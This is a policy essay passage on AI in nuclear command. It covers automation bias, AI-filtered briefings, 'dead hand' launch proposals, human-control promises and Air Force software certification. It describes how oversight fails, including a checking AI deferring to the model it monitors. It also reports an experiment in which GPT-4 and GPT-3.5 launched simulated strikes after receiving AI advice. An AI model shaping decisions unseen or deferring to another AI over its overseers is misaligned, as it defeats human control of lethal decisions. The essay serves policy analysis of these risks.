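A high volume of recommendations, like trust in the system, can lead people to approve them without proper checking. Citing the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*, Keating writes that Israeli personnel in the early part of the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system for selecting targets, although the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

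Keating also cites a Bloomberg report that US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, with help from Maven. One team reviewing them one at a time would have had 86 seconds for each. The number of teams is not public, and planners may have checked many of the targets beforehand. But if a machine can propose targets faster than people can check them, either the people slow the operation down or the checks get shorter.

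### Choosing what leaders see

Even a careful leader can check only the information they receive. Suppose that, of the 400 crisis reports in the earlier example, 40 suggest that an enemy is preparing to attack and 360 suggest that it isn't. A model that has learned to treat alarming reports as important selects eight of the 40 and two of the 360 for the president's briefing. All ten reports are accurate, but 80% of them point to an attack, compared with 10% of the full set.

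Suppose a model selects ten of 400 reports for a president deciding whether to order a strike. The president still legally makes the decision and can refuse every option offered. But if the president would have waited after reading a representative ten from the same 400, the model's selection determined the outcome, even though nobody delegated the decision to it and no machine overruled anyone. The same can happen when software leaves an option off the president's list.

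Human staff also filter information and have biases. But a president can ask an aide what they left out and why, and aides from different agencies will probably leave out different things. If the agencies all use the same model, their briefings may leave out the same things and appear to confirm each other. The president might also not know that a model had chosen what to include.

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who once ran the Maven programme, thinks this indirect influence is easy to underestimate. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) argues that banning AI from authorising a launch is relatively simple, and that the harder problem is AI outside the nuclear command system. For example, a language model may help draft an ordinary intelligence assessment, which a nuclear planner may later use without knowing that a model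 helped write it. The ship report entered the planning of an operation in a similar way.

Several states have promised to follow a rule that a human must authorise every nuclear launch. A president who authorised a launch after being misled by a filtered briefing would still be complying with that rule.

### Making oversight real

The simplest proposal is disclosure. Shanahan wants US leaders to require an explicit label whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear planning. He also wants studies that trace how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions, and "red teams" that try to make those systems fail.

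A label would have addressed one weakness in the ship case by telling readers to check the content instead of trusting the format. But if nearly every report carries the label, as seems likely within a few years, readers will probably stop noticing it. Attaching the evidence for each important claim would be more useful, because a reader could then open the cargo list instead of just learning that a chatbot had read it.

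The three senators asked for strong professional standards to keep AI errors out of intelligence reports, especially reports that could prompt action against a nuclear-armed adversary. Schuler, citing CNN, writes that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched a strategy in January 2026 to speed up military use of AI and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", which may well include checks of the kind the senators want.

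Software can do some of the checking. After the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir upgraded its Maven Smart System to re-review the underlying intelligence before making recommendations, according to Keating's account of Bloomberg's reporting. This could catch an outdated entry that a hurried officer would miss, but not if the second review used the same outdated database.

A second AI used to check the first may defer to it. The student who ran the North Korea experiment also ran it on two language models, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched a strike in the final crisis. With advice from an AI that had been reliable until then, GPT-4 launched in 40% of runs and GPT-3.5 in 90%. Both models are long out of date, and current ones may do much better, but the result is still a reason to give a checking model the raw data and withhold the first model's conclusion.

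Saltini and Pan would judge the whole system by its results. They argue that keeping a human in the loop gives a false sense of security unless someone estimates how often the human and the other safeguards would fail. They borrow their method from the regulation of nuclear power plants, where engineers draw an *event tree*, a diagram of each step at which an accident could continue or stop. They suggest a possible target of keeping the risk of an accidental launch below one in ten million a year.

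Here is a simple version with mostly invented numbers. A model produces a false threat report once a year. Automatic checks miss 1% of such reports, operators pass on 9% of what remains, and leaders launch on one in a thousand of the reports that reach them. The yearly risk is

1 × 0.01 × 0.09 × 0.001 = 9 in 10 million,

which is nine times the target. If operators pass on 31%, as the people with the reliable AI did in the experiment, the risk is 31 in 10 million. If leaders are also more inclined to believe a report because the operators approved it, and act on one in a hundred, the risk is 310 in 10 million.

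The tree is useful because it shows which assumption matters most, but nobody could confirm the total by observation. Confirming it would take about 30 million years without an accident, by the rule of three. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that states may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence, and that human and organisational failures are especially hard to assess with these methods. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would reveal how little a promise of human control guarantees on its own.

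Redesigning the overseer's job might help. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on research into work motivation, recommends giving overseers a role they find meaningful and a chance to master the system. This addresses self-control and fitting intentions, which rules about approval usually ignore. But the workshops did not measure whether people in redesigned jobs catch more errors.

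Training on failures has the most direct experimental support of these proposals, though only from one small study. In the North Korea experiment, seeing the AI make one obvious mistake removed nearly all of the AI's effect on launches. A military could repeat the test with its own crews by mixing false reports with true ones and recording how many of each they approved. This would measure both automation bias and undue distrust.

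It is difficult to make the test realistic. Crews who know they are in an exercise will probably check more carefully than usual, so the best measurement would come from inserting false reports into normal work without warning. That would be reckless in nuclear command, where the false alarm of November 1979 began when a simulated attack reached the live displays. The tests would therefore have to run on separate equipment, with crews who knew that any attack on the screen was simulated.

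## Whether leaders have reason to hand over launch decisions

Improving human oversight matters only while states keep people in the launch decision. A few American strategists have argued that the United States should be ready to let a machine order retaliation for a surprise attack. Very few scholars agree, and some analysts think no leader would accept the idea.

### The argument for an American "dead hand"

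The clearest case for delegation comes from two deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. It rests on four premises:

1. A nuclear first strike could kill American leaders or cut them off from their forces.
2. New weapons are shrinking the time leaders have to respond before that happens.
3. An enemy who thinks retaliation might not come has less reason to hold back.
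4. A machine could guarantee retaliation.

Lowther and McGiffin conclude that the United States may need an AI system that detects an attack, picks a response the president has already approved and orders the launch. They also consider three alternatives. The country could build forces able to survive a surprise attack, for example by moving land-based missiles around on roads and railways. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place missiles close to its adversaries, so that they too had only minutes to react and might prefer to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin see serious drawbacks in every option, including the AI system, and call AI "no panacea".

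Lowther and McGiffin (2024) explained the design more fully five years later, in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. A newly elected president would go through a set of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would analyse warning data faster and remind the president of the response chosen for the most similar scenario. In automatic mode, it would order that response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary.

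In Lowther and McGiffin's design, AI would do only narrow jobs, such as interpreting infrared signals. Several algorithms of different designs would do each job, and a person would step in if the algorithms disagreed. Lowther and McGiffin oppose using a general AI and say their design avoids giving AI the authority to decide.

That is only partly true. The president would choose the responses, but software would judge whether an attack was under way and which scenario it resembled. Suppose the president had planned for an attack by one missile and an attack by 200, and 40 missiles appeared. Whether the response was limited or all-out could depend on which formula an engineer had used to compare the numbers. By subtraction, 40 is closer to 1 (a difference of 39) than to 200 (a difference of 160), but by ratio it is closer to 200 (a factor of 5) than to 1 (a factor of 40).

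The American proposal is also riskier than Perimeter in one respect. According to published accounts, Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, whereas the American system could respond to missiles still in flight. A false alarm like the one in November 1979 could therefore start a war. Using several algorithms would not help much if they all received the same simulated attack.

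### Would killing the leaders prevent retaliation?

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, a reply to the original proposal, accepts that submarines off the coast could hit Washington with cruise missiles that are hard to detect. But he points out that Soviet submarines could have done this too, and that the United States responded by spreading its leaders among several fixed and mobile command posts.

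An attacker would also have to stop the submarines from firing back. If four are at sea and each has an independent 90% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%. But if there is also a 10% chance that no launch order reaches any of them, the chance of retaliation falls to about 90%.

A launch order might fail to arrive because everyone who could give it is dead, or because the transmitters are gone. A machine in a command centre would fix only the first problem, since its order would need the transmitters too. Better transmitters, relay aircraft or radio rockets would address the second, and none of them needs an automatic trigger.

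O'Brien suggests sending submarines out with a "letter of last resort", sealed instructions from the head of government for use if the government has been destroyed. The crew could follow them even if the transmitters were destroyed too. He also proposes more mobile command posts and restoring mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft, which would give a president more hours in relative safety.

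Leaders can also delegate launch decisions to officers, as American presidents did for much of the Cold War. An officer might launch by mistake or without good reason. But an officer who has lost contact with Washington can also wait, try another radio or notice that no city has been hit. Delegating to people therefore makes it possible to launch after the leaders have been killed, while keeping some chance of catching a false alarm.

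The case for relying on submarines could weaken if AI made them easier to find. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former US officials disagree about how soon this might happen. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department, thinks the United States can't count on hiding such large submarines even for the next five to ten years. Pranay Vaddi, who directed arms control policy at the National Security Council, doesn't think they will become easy to find soon, but says that even a 10% increase in risk might change how the United States deploys its forces. If McGuire is right, the United States would have more reason to spread its forces across different kinds of launcher. Its leaders might also feel more pressure to launch early, which would make automation look more attractive.

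### Is warning time shrinking?

Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer who says a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. Singer agrees in the AI Frontiers essay that hypersonic weapons could cut decision time to less than ten minutes, but unlike Lowther and McGiffin, he concludes that arms control should limit them. O'Brien argues that a glide vehicle on a long route is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so leaders would have more time.

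They may be talking about different parts of the warning process. Infrared satellites would detect the launch of a long-range glider as early as any other missile's, but ground radars would pick it up later. Leaders willing to act on the satellite report would have at least as much time as before, while those who waited for radar confirmation could have much less. Cruise missiles launched nearby are a more serious problem, though not a new one.

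Even with very little warning, leaders would need a machine to make the launch decision only if their country had to launch before the enemy's warheads landed. Launching on warning would save some land-based missiles and might destroy weapons the enemy had kept in reserve, but it would not stop the missiles already on their way. A country whose submarines can retaliate the next day can wait, so shorter warning times are at least as good an argument for forces that can survive an attack as for faster decisions.

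Lowther and McGiffin object that building such forces would radically change a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. It would also mean accepting that many Americans would die before the country responded. The cost is a real objection, but the deaths are a weaker one because an automatic launch would prevent them only by deterring the attack.

### Does a machine make the threat more believable?

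Automating launch decisions draws on an old idea in nuclear strategy, that one side can make the other back down by giving up its own ability to do so. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether handing a launch decision to a computer has a similar effect.

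The participants read a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia in 2030 and President Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against the invading troops. In one version Putin would make the final decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. They estimated the chance that Russia would carry out the threat and said whether Britain should join NATO in defying it.

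In the first study, of 800 members of the British public, people put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the computer would decide, and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. In a second study, of about 1,060 people, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision "rather than Putin". People still found the automated threat more believable, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on whether they wanted to defy it.

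The third study is the most relevant because its participants were 117 members of the British Parliament. They thought the automated threat was about as likely as the human one to lead to nuclear use (39.1% against 38.5%), but they were about 9 percentage points less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify.

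These results give some support to the idea that automation can help a state intimidate others, but they are less relevant to retaliation. Starting a nuclear war over Estonia would be an extraordinary step, so other states could easily doubt that Putin would do it. Most adversaries probably already believe that the United States would retaliate for a nuclear attack on its own cities, so automating that decision would remove less doubt.

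Participants in the experiments also learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real state would struggle to prove this because, as Horowitz and colleagues point out, automation is software, and an adversary can't easily see before a crisis what it will do. A leader could therefore give up the ability to back down without the adversary noticing. Moscow did not tell Washington about Perimeter, because the system's purpose was to reassure Soviet leaders.

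### What a guarantee would have to be worth

Making retaliation more certain does not always improve deterrence. Suppose an attacker would gain something worth 1 if there were no retaliation and lose 100 if there were. Attacking makes sense only if the chance of retaliation is below about 1%, so raising that chance from 90% to 99% would not change the attacker's decision. It could matter to an attacker who was desperate or badly misinformed, but a badly misinformed attacker might also doubt that the automated system would retaliate.

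Leaders would have to weigh this benefit against the risk that the machine launches by mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a deliberate first strike is 1 in 1,000 a year and the machine would halve it. The machine would then prevent one attack every 2,000 years on average. If it caused an accidental launch more often than that, it would make nuclear war more likely.

Switching the machine on only in a crisis would not remove the problem. With one crisis a decade, a limit of one accidental launch in 2,000 years would allow at most one in 200 crises. By the rule of three, testers would need about 600 crises without an accidental launch to be 95% confident that the machine met this standard. Such a test would be impractical even if these numbers were off by a factor of ten in either direction.

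McGuire reaches a similar conclusion without a calculation. He told ChinaTalk that the United States has planned extensively for the loss of its leaders and is confident that its forces would carry out a president's order, so removing the human would add a lot of risk for little benefit. His argument seems right, at least for the United States.

### Singer's case that no leader will delegate

Peter W. Singer goes further in the June 2026 AI Frontiers essay, arguing that no government is likely to hand launch decisions to a machine, however good the technology becomes. His main argument is political, but he also mentions the lack of training data, the risk that opponents could manipulate a model's inputs, and existing legal limits.

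Using nuclear weapons would be the most important decision of a leader's life, and people who reach the top of a government usually trust their own judgement. Singer doubts that a president would let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone start a nuclear war. In a democracy, proposing to let AI make launch decisions would probably end the proposer's career. Authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch.

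Singer also argues that militaries have less need for AI in nuclear war than in conventional war. In a conventional war, forces have to find small moving targets, hit them and check the damage thousands of times, and AI's speed helps with this. Nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners chose long before, so speed in finding targets matters much less. Singer adds that a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

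Some of the history supports him. McGuire recalls suggesting at the White House in 2021 that the United States should promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions. Defence officials thought this was odd because they couldn't see why anyone would want to use AI that way. Vaddi adds in the same ChinaTalk discussion that the country could have fed its war plan into a computer long ago, without any AI, and chose not to.

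Some people who want AI to do more in nuclear planning also support keeping a human in charge. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) writes for the conservative Heritage Foundation that responsible states can't let a computer decide whether to launch.

### Where the argument is weakest

Singer's case is strongest for a deliberate first strike by a secure state. It is weaker for retaliation after the leader's death, as a reader commented on the AI Frontiers essay. Leaders lose power by handing over decisions they could make themselves, but one who expects to die in the first few minutes of an attack would have no power to lose after that, and a machine that carries out his instructions would extend his power beyond his death.

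A leader's desire for control can even be a reason to automate, since a machine might seem more obedient than a general. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that only a few trusted people could control them. McGuire thinks Russia has more use for an automatic system than the United States because it has less confidence that its officers would carry out a launch order.

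Leaders with a small or vulnerable arsenal have more reason to hand over launch decisions. Horowitz and colleagues expect states that doubt they could retaliate to accept more risk from automation. North Korea is probably the best example. Its 2022 nuclear law calls for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers its command system. The law doesn't specify that a machine would launch the strike, so officers with standing orders could do it. But it does show that the country's leader is willing to commit in advance to a launch he might not be alive to order.

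The argument that targets are preselected counts more against using advanced AI than against automating the launch. If planners have already chosen the targets, nobody needs a learned model to find them, but a simple script could fire at them. Some targets also move. Vaddi gives the example of a mobile missile launcher in a forest, which AI might help to find.

The figure of 9,000 requests appears to come from *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), which examines public documents from 2023 and 2024. The Chinese military published these requests to attract companies, especially ones it had not worked with before, and many were for small, experimental projects lasting three to six months. The collection contains no classified documents, and the researchers identified no requests for major weapons systems, so a project to automate nuclear launch would be very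 unlikely to appear there.

A rough calculation shows how little the absence proves. Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance that China had such a project, and a 5% chance that a project of this kind would show up in public requests. After finding nothing, they should lower their estimate to

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 9.5%.

### Change without a decision

Singer may be right that no leader would sign an order giving a machine control of nuclear weapons, but a state could build most of the system needed without such an order. For example, a president could approve Lowther and McGiffin's manual mode as a planning aid. Most of the software for the automatic mode would then be in place, and a later president could turn that mode on in a crisis, when there was little time to debate it.

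The advice leaders receive could also change gradually. Peters wants the Pentagon to build models of Chinese leaders to estimate how they would react to an American attack. In his example, destroying a naval base on Hainan island might carry a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on US bases, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. He would treat these estimates as one input among several, but argues that it would be irresponsible to ignore a model that predicts better than people do.

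That would be a good argument if anyone could show that the model predicts better. To check the 2% figure, testers would need many comparable American attacks on China, and there have been none. Commanders might still find it hard to ignore such a precise number, especially if it was the only one they had.

Delegation may also spread once a war has started. McGuire wants a human to make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but he expects people would delegate many later decisions, possibly some to AI. Vaddi imagines a president approving a broad plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. Autonomous weapons already in the region would then find and attack individual launchers. No US nuclear weapon works this way now, and he is thinking decades ahead. Even if the autonomous weapons were conventional, an enemy losing its nuclear launchers to them might fire its remaining nuclear weapons.

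### How far integration has gone

The United States has disclosed the most. At a 2025 conference covered in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command said AI should choose the fastest and safest route for a message from the president to the forces. A Space Force officer on the same panel wanted AI to predict when equipment would need maintenance. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2024 that he hoped AI would let planners bring the president options in minutes instead of hours. Each officer either described the launch decision as a human one or spoke only of supporting roles for AI.

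Neuman's example shows how hard it can be to keep human oversight meaningful even when AI has only a supporting role. He said people couldn't tell which of many routes an enemy had compromised, so AI would have to choose. He also said a human must stay in the loop in case the data were corrupt. But a person who can't judge the routes has no obvious way to notice that the AI has picked a bad one.

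These were mostly hopes, and they don't seem to have become a priority. Scharre and Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (24 June 2026) judged that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continues, such as using AI to protect nuclear command networks from cyberattack, but the department is mainly interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work.

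The evidence on other nuclear-armed states is much thinner:

| State | What public sources report | What they leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Cybersecurity work; plans for message routing, maintenance and faster planning | Which tools are in service and how well they performed in tests |
| Russia | A former missile-force commander says Perimeter works and Russia has improved it; a command centre in Moscow combines data for conventional and nuclear operations | Whether either contains a learned model, and what Perimeter's crew can refuse |
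| China | Requests for AI that predicts political events, fuses sensor data and supports commanders | Whether any of this reaches nuclear command |
| Britain and France | Public commitments to human control | What AI their command systems contain |
| India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea | Very little | Almost everything |

Lowther and McGiffin cite the statement about Perimeter from an interview with Viktor Yesin, who led Russia's missile forces in the 1990s. Yesin was well placed to know, but Russia benefits if its adversaries believe the system works.

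China has reasons both to adopt AI and to be careful with it. Probasco and colleagues write that the Chinese military sees AI decision aids as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Chinese officials worry more about missing a disarming attack than about false alarms, and are investing in AI partly for that reason. A military with this priority might well accept more false alarms.

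Chinese specialists have also published doubts about military AI. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviews 59 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022 by military officers, defence engineers and academics. Many of the writers saw AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the United States, but feared China was still behind in developing and fielding it. They were writing about military AI in general, before the current generation of models, so their doubts are only indirect evidence about nuclear command today.

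The two main reasons for automating a launch are to frighten enemies and to reassure a state's own leaders. A state would have to tell its enemies about the system to frighten them, but if it wanted only to reassure its leaders, as the Soviet Union apparently did, it could keep the system secret for years. The lack of any announcement is therefore decent evidence that no state is now using an automatic launch system as a threat, but weak evidence that none has built one.

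## What laws, promises and weapon-safety rules forbid

No treaty forbids a state from building an automatic launch system. The existing limits are a few political promises, some American law and policy, and the safety rules for software in American nuclear weapons. Most apply to the launch decision and what follows it, and few cover the software that warns or advises the people who make that decision.

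### The wording of the main promises

| Instrument | Operative words | Whom it binds | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, British and French commitment, 2022 | Human "control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Three governments, politically | Which actions are critical, and how much involvement is enough |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The United States and China, politically | Warning, advice and the sending of orders |
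| Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 | AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" | The US government, as a statement of policy | Early warning and advice |
| US Strategic Command's statement, 2025 | A human stays "in the loop" | The command itself | Which steps count as the loop |
| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Nuclear-armed states should keep command systems that use AI under human control | Nobody, legally | What human control requires |

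Whether a promise covers AI that informs a nuclear decision depends on its wording. Suppose a learned detector wrongly reports 200 missiles, a language model drafts a single response, and the president approves it seven minutes later. Officers authenticate the order and turn their keys. This is consistent with the Biden-Xi statement because a human made the decision. Of the promises states have made to each other, only the 2022 commitment clearly applies to the detector and the language model, because both informed the decision.

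Even the 2022 commitment might not have been broken. Warning software already raises alerts without anyone's approval, so "involvement" can't require a person to approve every step. It might require only that an officer see the report before passing it on.

The two promises between states also cover few states. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are not parties to either.

The UN resolution was meant for all nuclear-armed states. About 115 states voted for it, fewer than ten voted against it, including the United States and Russia, and more than 40 abstained. A vote against the resolution doesn't show that a government wants machines to launch weapons, since the United States had already promised to keep humans in control. A government might accept that principle but not want other states to set terms for its command system. It might also dislike a text about AI's risks because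 it hopes AI will improve its early warning.

### Section 1638

Section 1638 is the only item in the table that a legislature has enacted. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the section's main sentence, under which AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, whether through how weapons function, how crews validate messages from their commanders, or the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the ..." on nuclear use.

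The second item is useful because it is not in any of the international promises. If a learned model checked whether launch orders were genuine and sometimes accepted a forged one, it would violate the policy even though it did not decide whether to launch.

The section offers limited protection. Its title in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, describes it as a "Sense of Congress", the usual label for an opinion that creates no enforceable duty. The section also contains a statement of policy, which uses "should" rather than "shall". The human action it protects is in the "execution" of a presidential decision, after the president has received the warning and the advice.

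This gap seems deliberate. The advocacy group Encode worked with congressional staff on the section, and its *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* describes the section as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications. Encode also writes that the section ensures human control over the final authorisation. That claim is too strong, because the provision states what the government's AI should not do but sets no penalty. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) links the human-action policy to the position Biden and China had taken.

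### What changed in June 2026

The United States used to have a firmer rule. In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, on AI in national security. The accompanying framework prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions.

President Trump replaced the earlier memorandum in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds it "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework and its nuclear prohibition. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls the old memorandum outdated and a burden on American AI adoption.

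The memorandum's public text never mentions nuclear weapons, so it would be wrong to conclude that the administration wants AI to launch them. The memorandum ordered a classified annex, which may mention them, and an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, both within 90 days. Section 1638 still stands, because a president can't repeal a statute by memorandum. But the clearest public prohibition in US policy appears to be gone, and the memorandum doesn't replace it with anything equally specific.

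The new memorandum requires all national security AI, which would include systems for warning and advice, to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Its definition of robustness includes maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions". That is a sensible requirement for a missile-warning model, but nobody can demonstrate that a model meets it without data on real attacks. Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it "as needed", which would work for software that routes messages but not for a missile launch, since nobody can correct a launch afterwards.

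In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz point out that Trump's memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI use. The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. An AI company's own ban on nuclear uses would be a weak safeguard, because the company could lose its government contracts for enforcing it.

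Some members of Congress want a binding prohibition. Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence* describes a Senate bill, S. 4113, that would bar the Pentagon from using AI "to execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Senate's defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 also addresses "using AI to decide a nuclear launch", according to a summary by PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation. BillTrack50 reports that in July 2026 the Senate withdrew a motion to begin considering that bill.

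A ban on AI executing a launch might stop a learned model from sending the launch signal after the president had given the order, but it wouldn't clearly stop a model from choosing when to launch and leaving officers to turn the keys. A ban on AI deciding to launch might prevent that choice, but it wouldn't clearly stop a model from sending the signal once the president had decided. A good law would cover both executing and deciding, and it would still have to deal separately with AI used for warning and advice.

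### Safety rules for software inside the weapons

The rules for software that handles the weapons themselves are far more detailed. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), revised in 2022, is a 60-page manual for everyone who designs, buys or operates Air Force nuclear weapon systems. It covers software that processes data used to target, arm, authorise, launch or monitor a weapon.

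The manual's main concept is the *critical signal*, an action or message that helps ready a weapon for use or makes it safe again. An authorised person must initiate any signal that readies a weapon. Software may send the final, irreversible launch signal only after two separate human actions that nobody could perform by accident, but one action is enough to cancel.

The final signal can be automatic if people have already taken the earlier steps, such as prearming and authorising the weapon. But an authorisation code that operators enter before the nuclear mission starts doesn't count as one of the two. This seems to exclude a system that launches on a standing approval given months earlier, as in the American "dead hand" proposal.

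The Air Force also says designers should avoid any system that "automatically prearms a weapon unless the operator activates a switch". It wants arming to require a human action (a human in the loop), rather than proceed unless a human intervenes (a human on the loop).

The manual's rules on predictability, testing and changes are just as strict:

- **Predictability.** The code must run deterministically and use the same layout of memory every time. The recommended programming languages are Ada, C and C++, and software can't have the ability to rewrite its own instructions.
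- **Testing.** A separate organisation checks any component that can start, alter or validate a critical signal. It has to show that the component performs its authorised functions "and nothing else", and it also looks for sabotage.
- **Changes.** Only certified versions may go into service. If developers modify a certified component of this kind, the testers analyse everything that connects to it. The frequent rolling updates that are normal for commercial software are not allowed.

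The testers write their own tests and keep them from the developers, and former testers can't join the development team for at least three years. Developers who know the tests can build a program that passes them and does little else. Machine-learning researchers keep test data out of training for a similar reason. At the end, the testers rebuild the program themselves and compare it with the delivered version bit by bit.

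### Could a learned model pass?

A classifier with frozen parameters is deterministic, so predictability would not be the main obstacle. An engineer could write it in C and run it on a dedicated chip. The parameters would still be subject to inspection, because the manual's definition of software includes data files and external parameters that affect what a weapon does.

The inspection requirement is harder for a classifier to meet. Testers have to evaluate software at the level of its source code, all of which should be "intelligible and easily audited". The code that runs a classifier could meet this standard, but the classifier's parameters could not.

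The standard tests could also give false reassurance. The manual's preferred way of finding unused code is *statement coverage*, running tests until they have executed every line of the program. This works better for scripts than for learned programs, as the meteor example shows. The scripted detector had three thresholds, so testers can try all 2³ = 8 combinations of passing and failing. One simulated attack and one quiet day would execute every line of the learned version, so both sets of weights would pass, including the one that mistakes a meteor for an attack.

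Testers could do better with a model that small by trying every input. If each of its three readings has 101 possible values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, there are 101³ (about a million) inputs, and a computer can run them all in moments. The manual accepts this kind of evidence in one place, where it allows a normally banned technique for spreading wear across memory chips if developers test every possible combination of addresses. Someone would still have to decide the right answer for each input to the classifier, including the one that looks like a meteor.

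This method fails for a model of useful size. An infrared image with 10,000 pixels and 256 brightness levels has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with about 24,000 digits. Testers can try only a tiny sample of these, so they can't show that the model does "nothing else" on the rest.

Here is how two kinds of learned model would probably fare, assuming that they could affect a critical signal:

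| Requirement | Small classifier with frozen parameters | Commercial language model working as an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same behaviour on every run | Can pass | Difficult, especially on shared hardware |
| No general-purpose computer | Can pass on a dedicated chip | Almost certainly fails |
| Cannot rewrite its own or other programs' instructions | Can pass | Fails if it can write and install code |
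| Full review of commercial source code | Can pass if the supplier provides it | Unlikely, and the parameters would remain unreadable |
| Performs only authorised functions | Can pass only if testers can try every input | Fails |

The bit-by-bit comparison could be easy or hard, depending on how testers treat the model. If they treat the parameters as a finished data file, they only have to confirm that the file is the right one. If they treat the training data as the source, they would have to repeat the training and get exactly the same parameters, which is feasible for a small model but very hard for a large one.

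So a tiny model might pass, but a realistic perception model probably wouldn't, and a language model has almost no chance under the present rules. But a programme office that can't meet a rule is supposed to obtain a "deviation", so an official could approve a learned model that failed some of the tests. The manual doesn't list any requirements for which deviations are ruled out.

The rules may also have loosened since. According to Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*, more than 80 specialists met for three days in 2025 to rewrite the manual. The Air Force wanted to keep up with new technology and give programmes more flexibility, while still meeting Pentagon safety standards. This doesn't mean it planned to allow learned models. But the 2022 manual requires some operating systems to have been on the market for at least five years. That requirement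 is in tension with the 2026 memorandum, in which the White House wants national security staff to have the most advanced commercial models "without delay".

### Where certification stops

Certification is strictest near the weapon and hardly applies to the parts of nuclear command where states are most likely to use AI. The manual's list of covered functions doesn't include detecting an attack, summarising intelligence or briefing a president.

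The manual doesn't require nuclear safety certification for software that plans aircraft missions, because an operator establishes "human intent" by entering the target data into the weapon system. Suppose a language model picks the wrong building and an officer copies the building's coordinates into the aircraft's computer. Under this rule, the target came from a human, even if the officer lacked the time or information to check it.

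Communications are a less clear case. Under the manual, a component affects a critical signal if it interprets the signal or can alter it harmfully. A relay that passes on an encrypted message does neither, because it can't read the message or change it undetected. An AI system that chose routes for encrypted launch orders might therefore be exempt from the strictest checks. Less strict checks are reasonable protection against forged orders, but they do less to ensure that genuine ones arrive.

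The manual does contain ideas that would be useful for warning systems. If a weapon has two navigation sources that work on different physical principles, each source may need less testing. But the software that combines them would most likely need the strictest testing, because an error there could spoil both. Missile warning systems that combine data from different sensors have the same structure.

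According to the manual, developers can also update less critical programs frequently if data flow only one way, from the critical software to those programs. A language model could then read a missile's status and draft a maintenance report, but it would have no channel for sending a command back. This is a stronger safeguard than telling the model not to interfere, but it doesn't help when the model's purpose is to supply information to the critical system.

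### Why other states can't easily check

The Air Force's testers can work this way because they have the source code, the hardware and permission to examine both. Foreign inspectors would have none of these. A state that let a rival inspect its command software would also be showing the rival how to attack that software.

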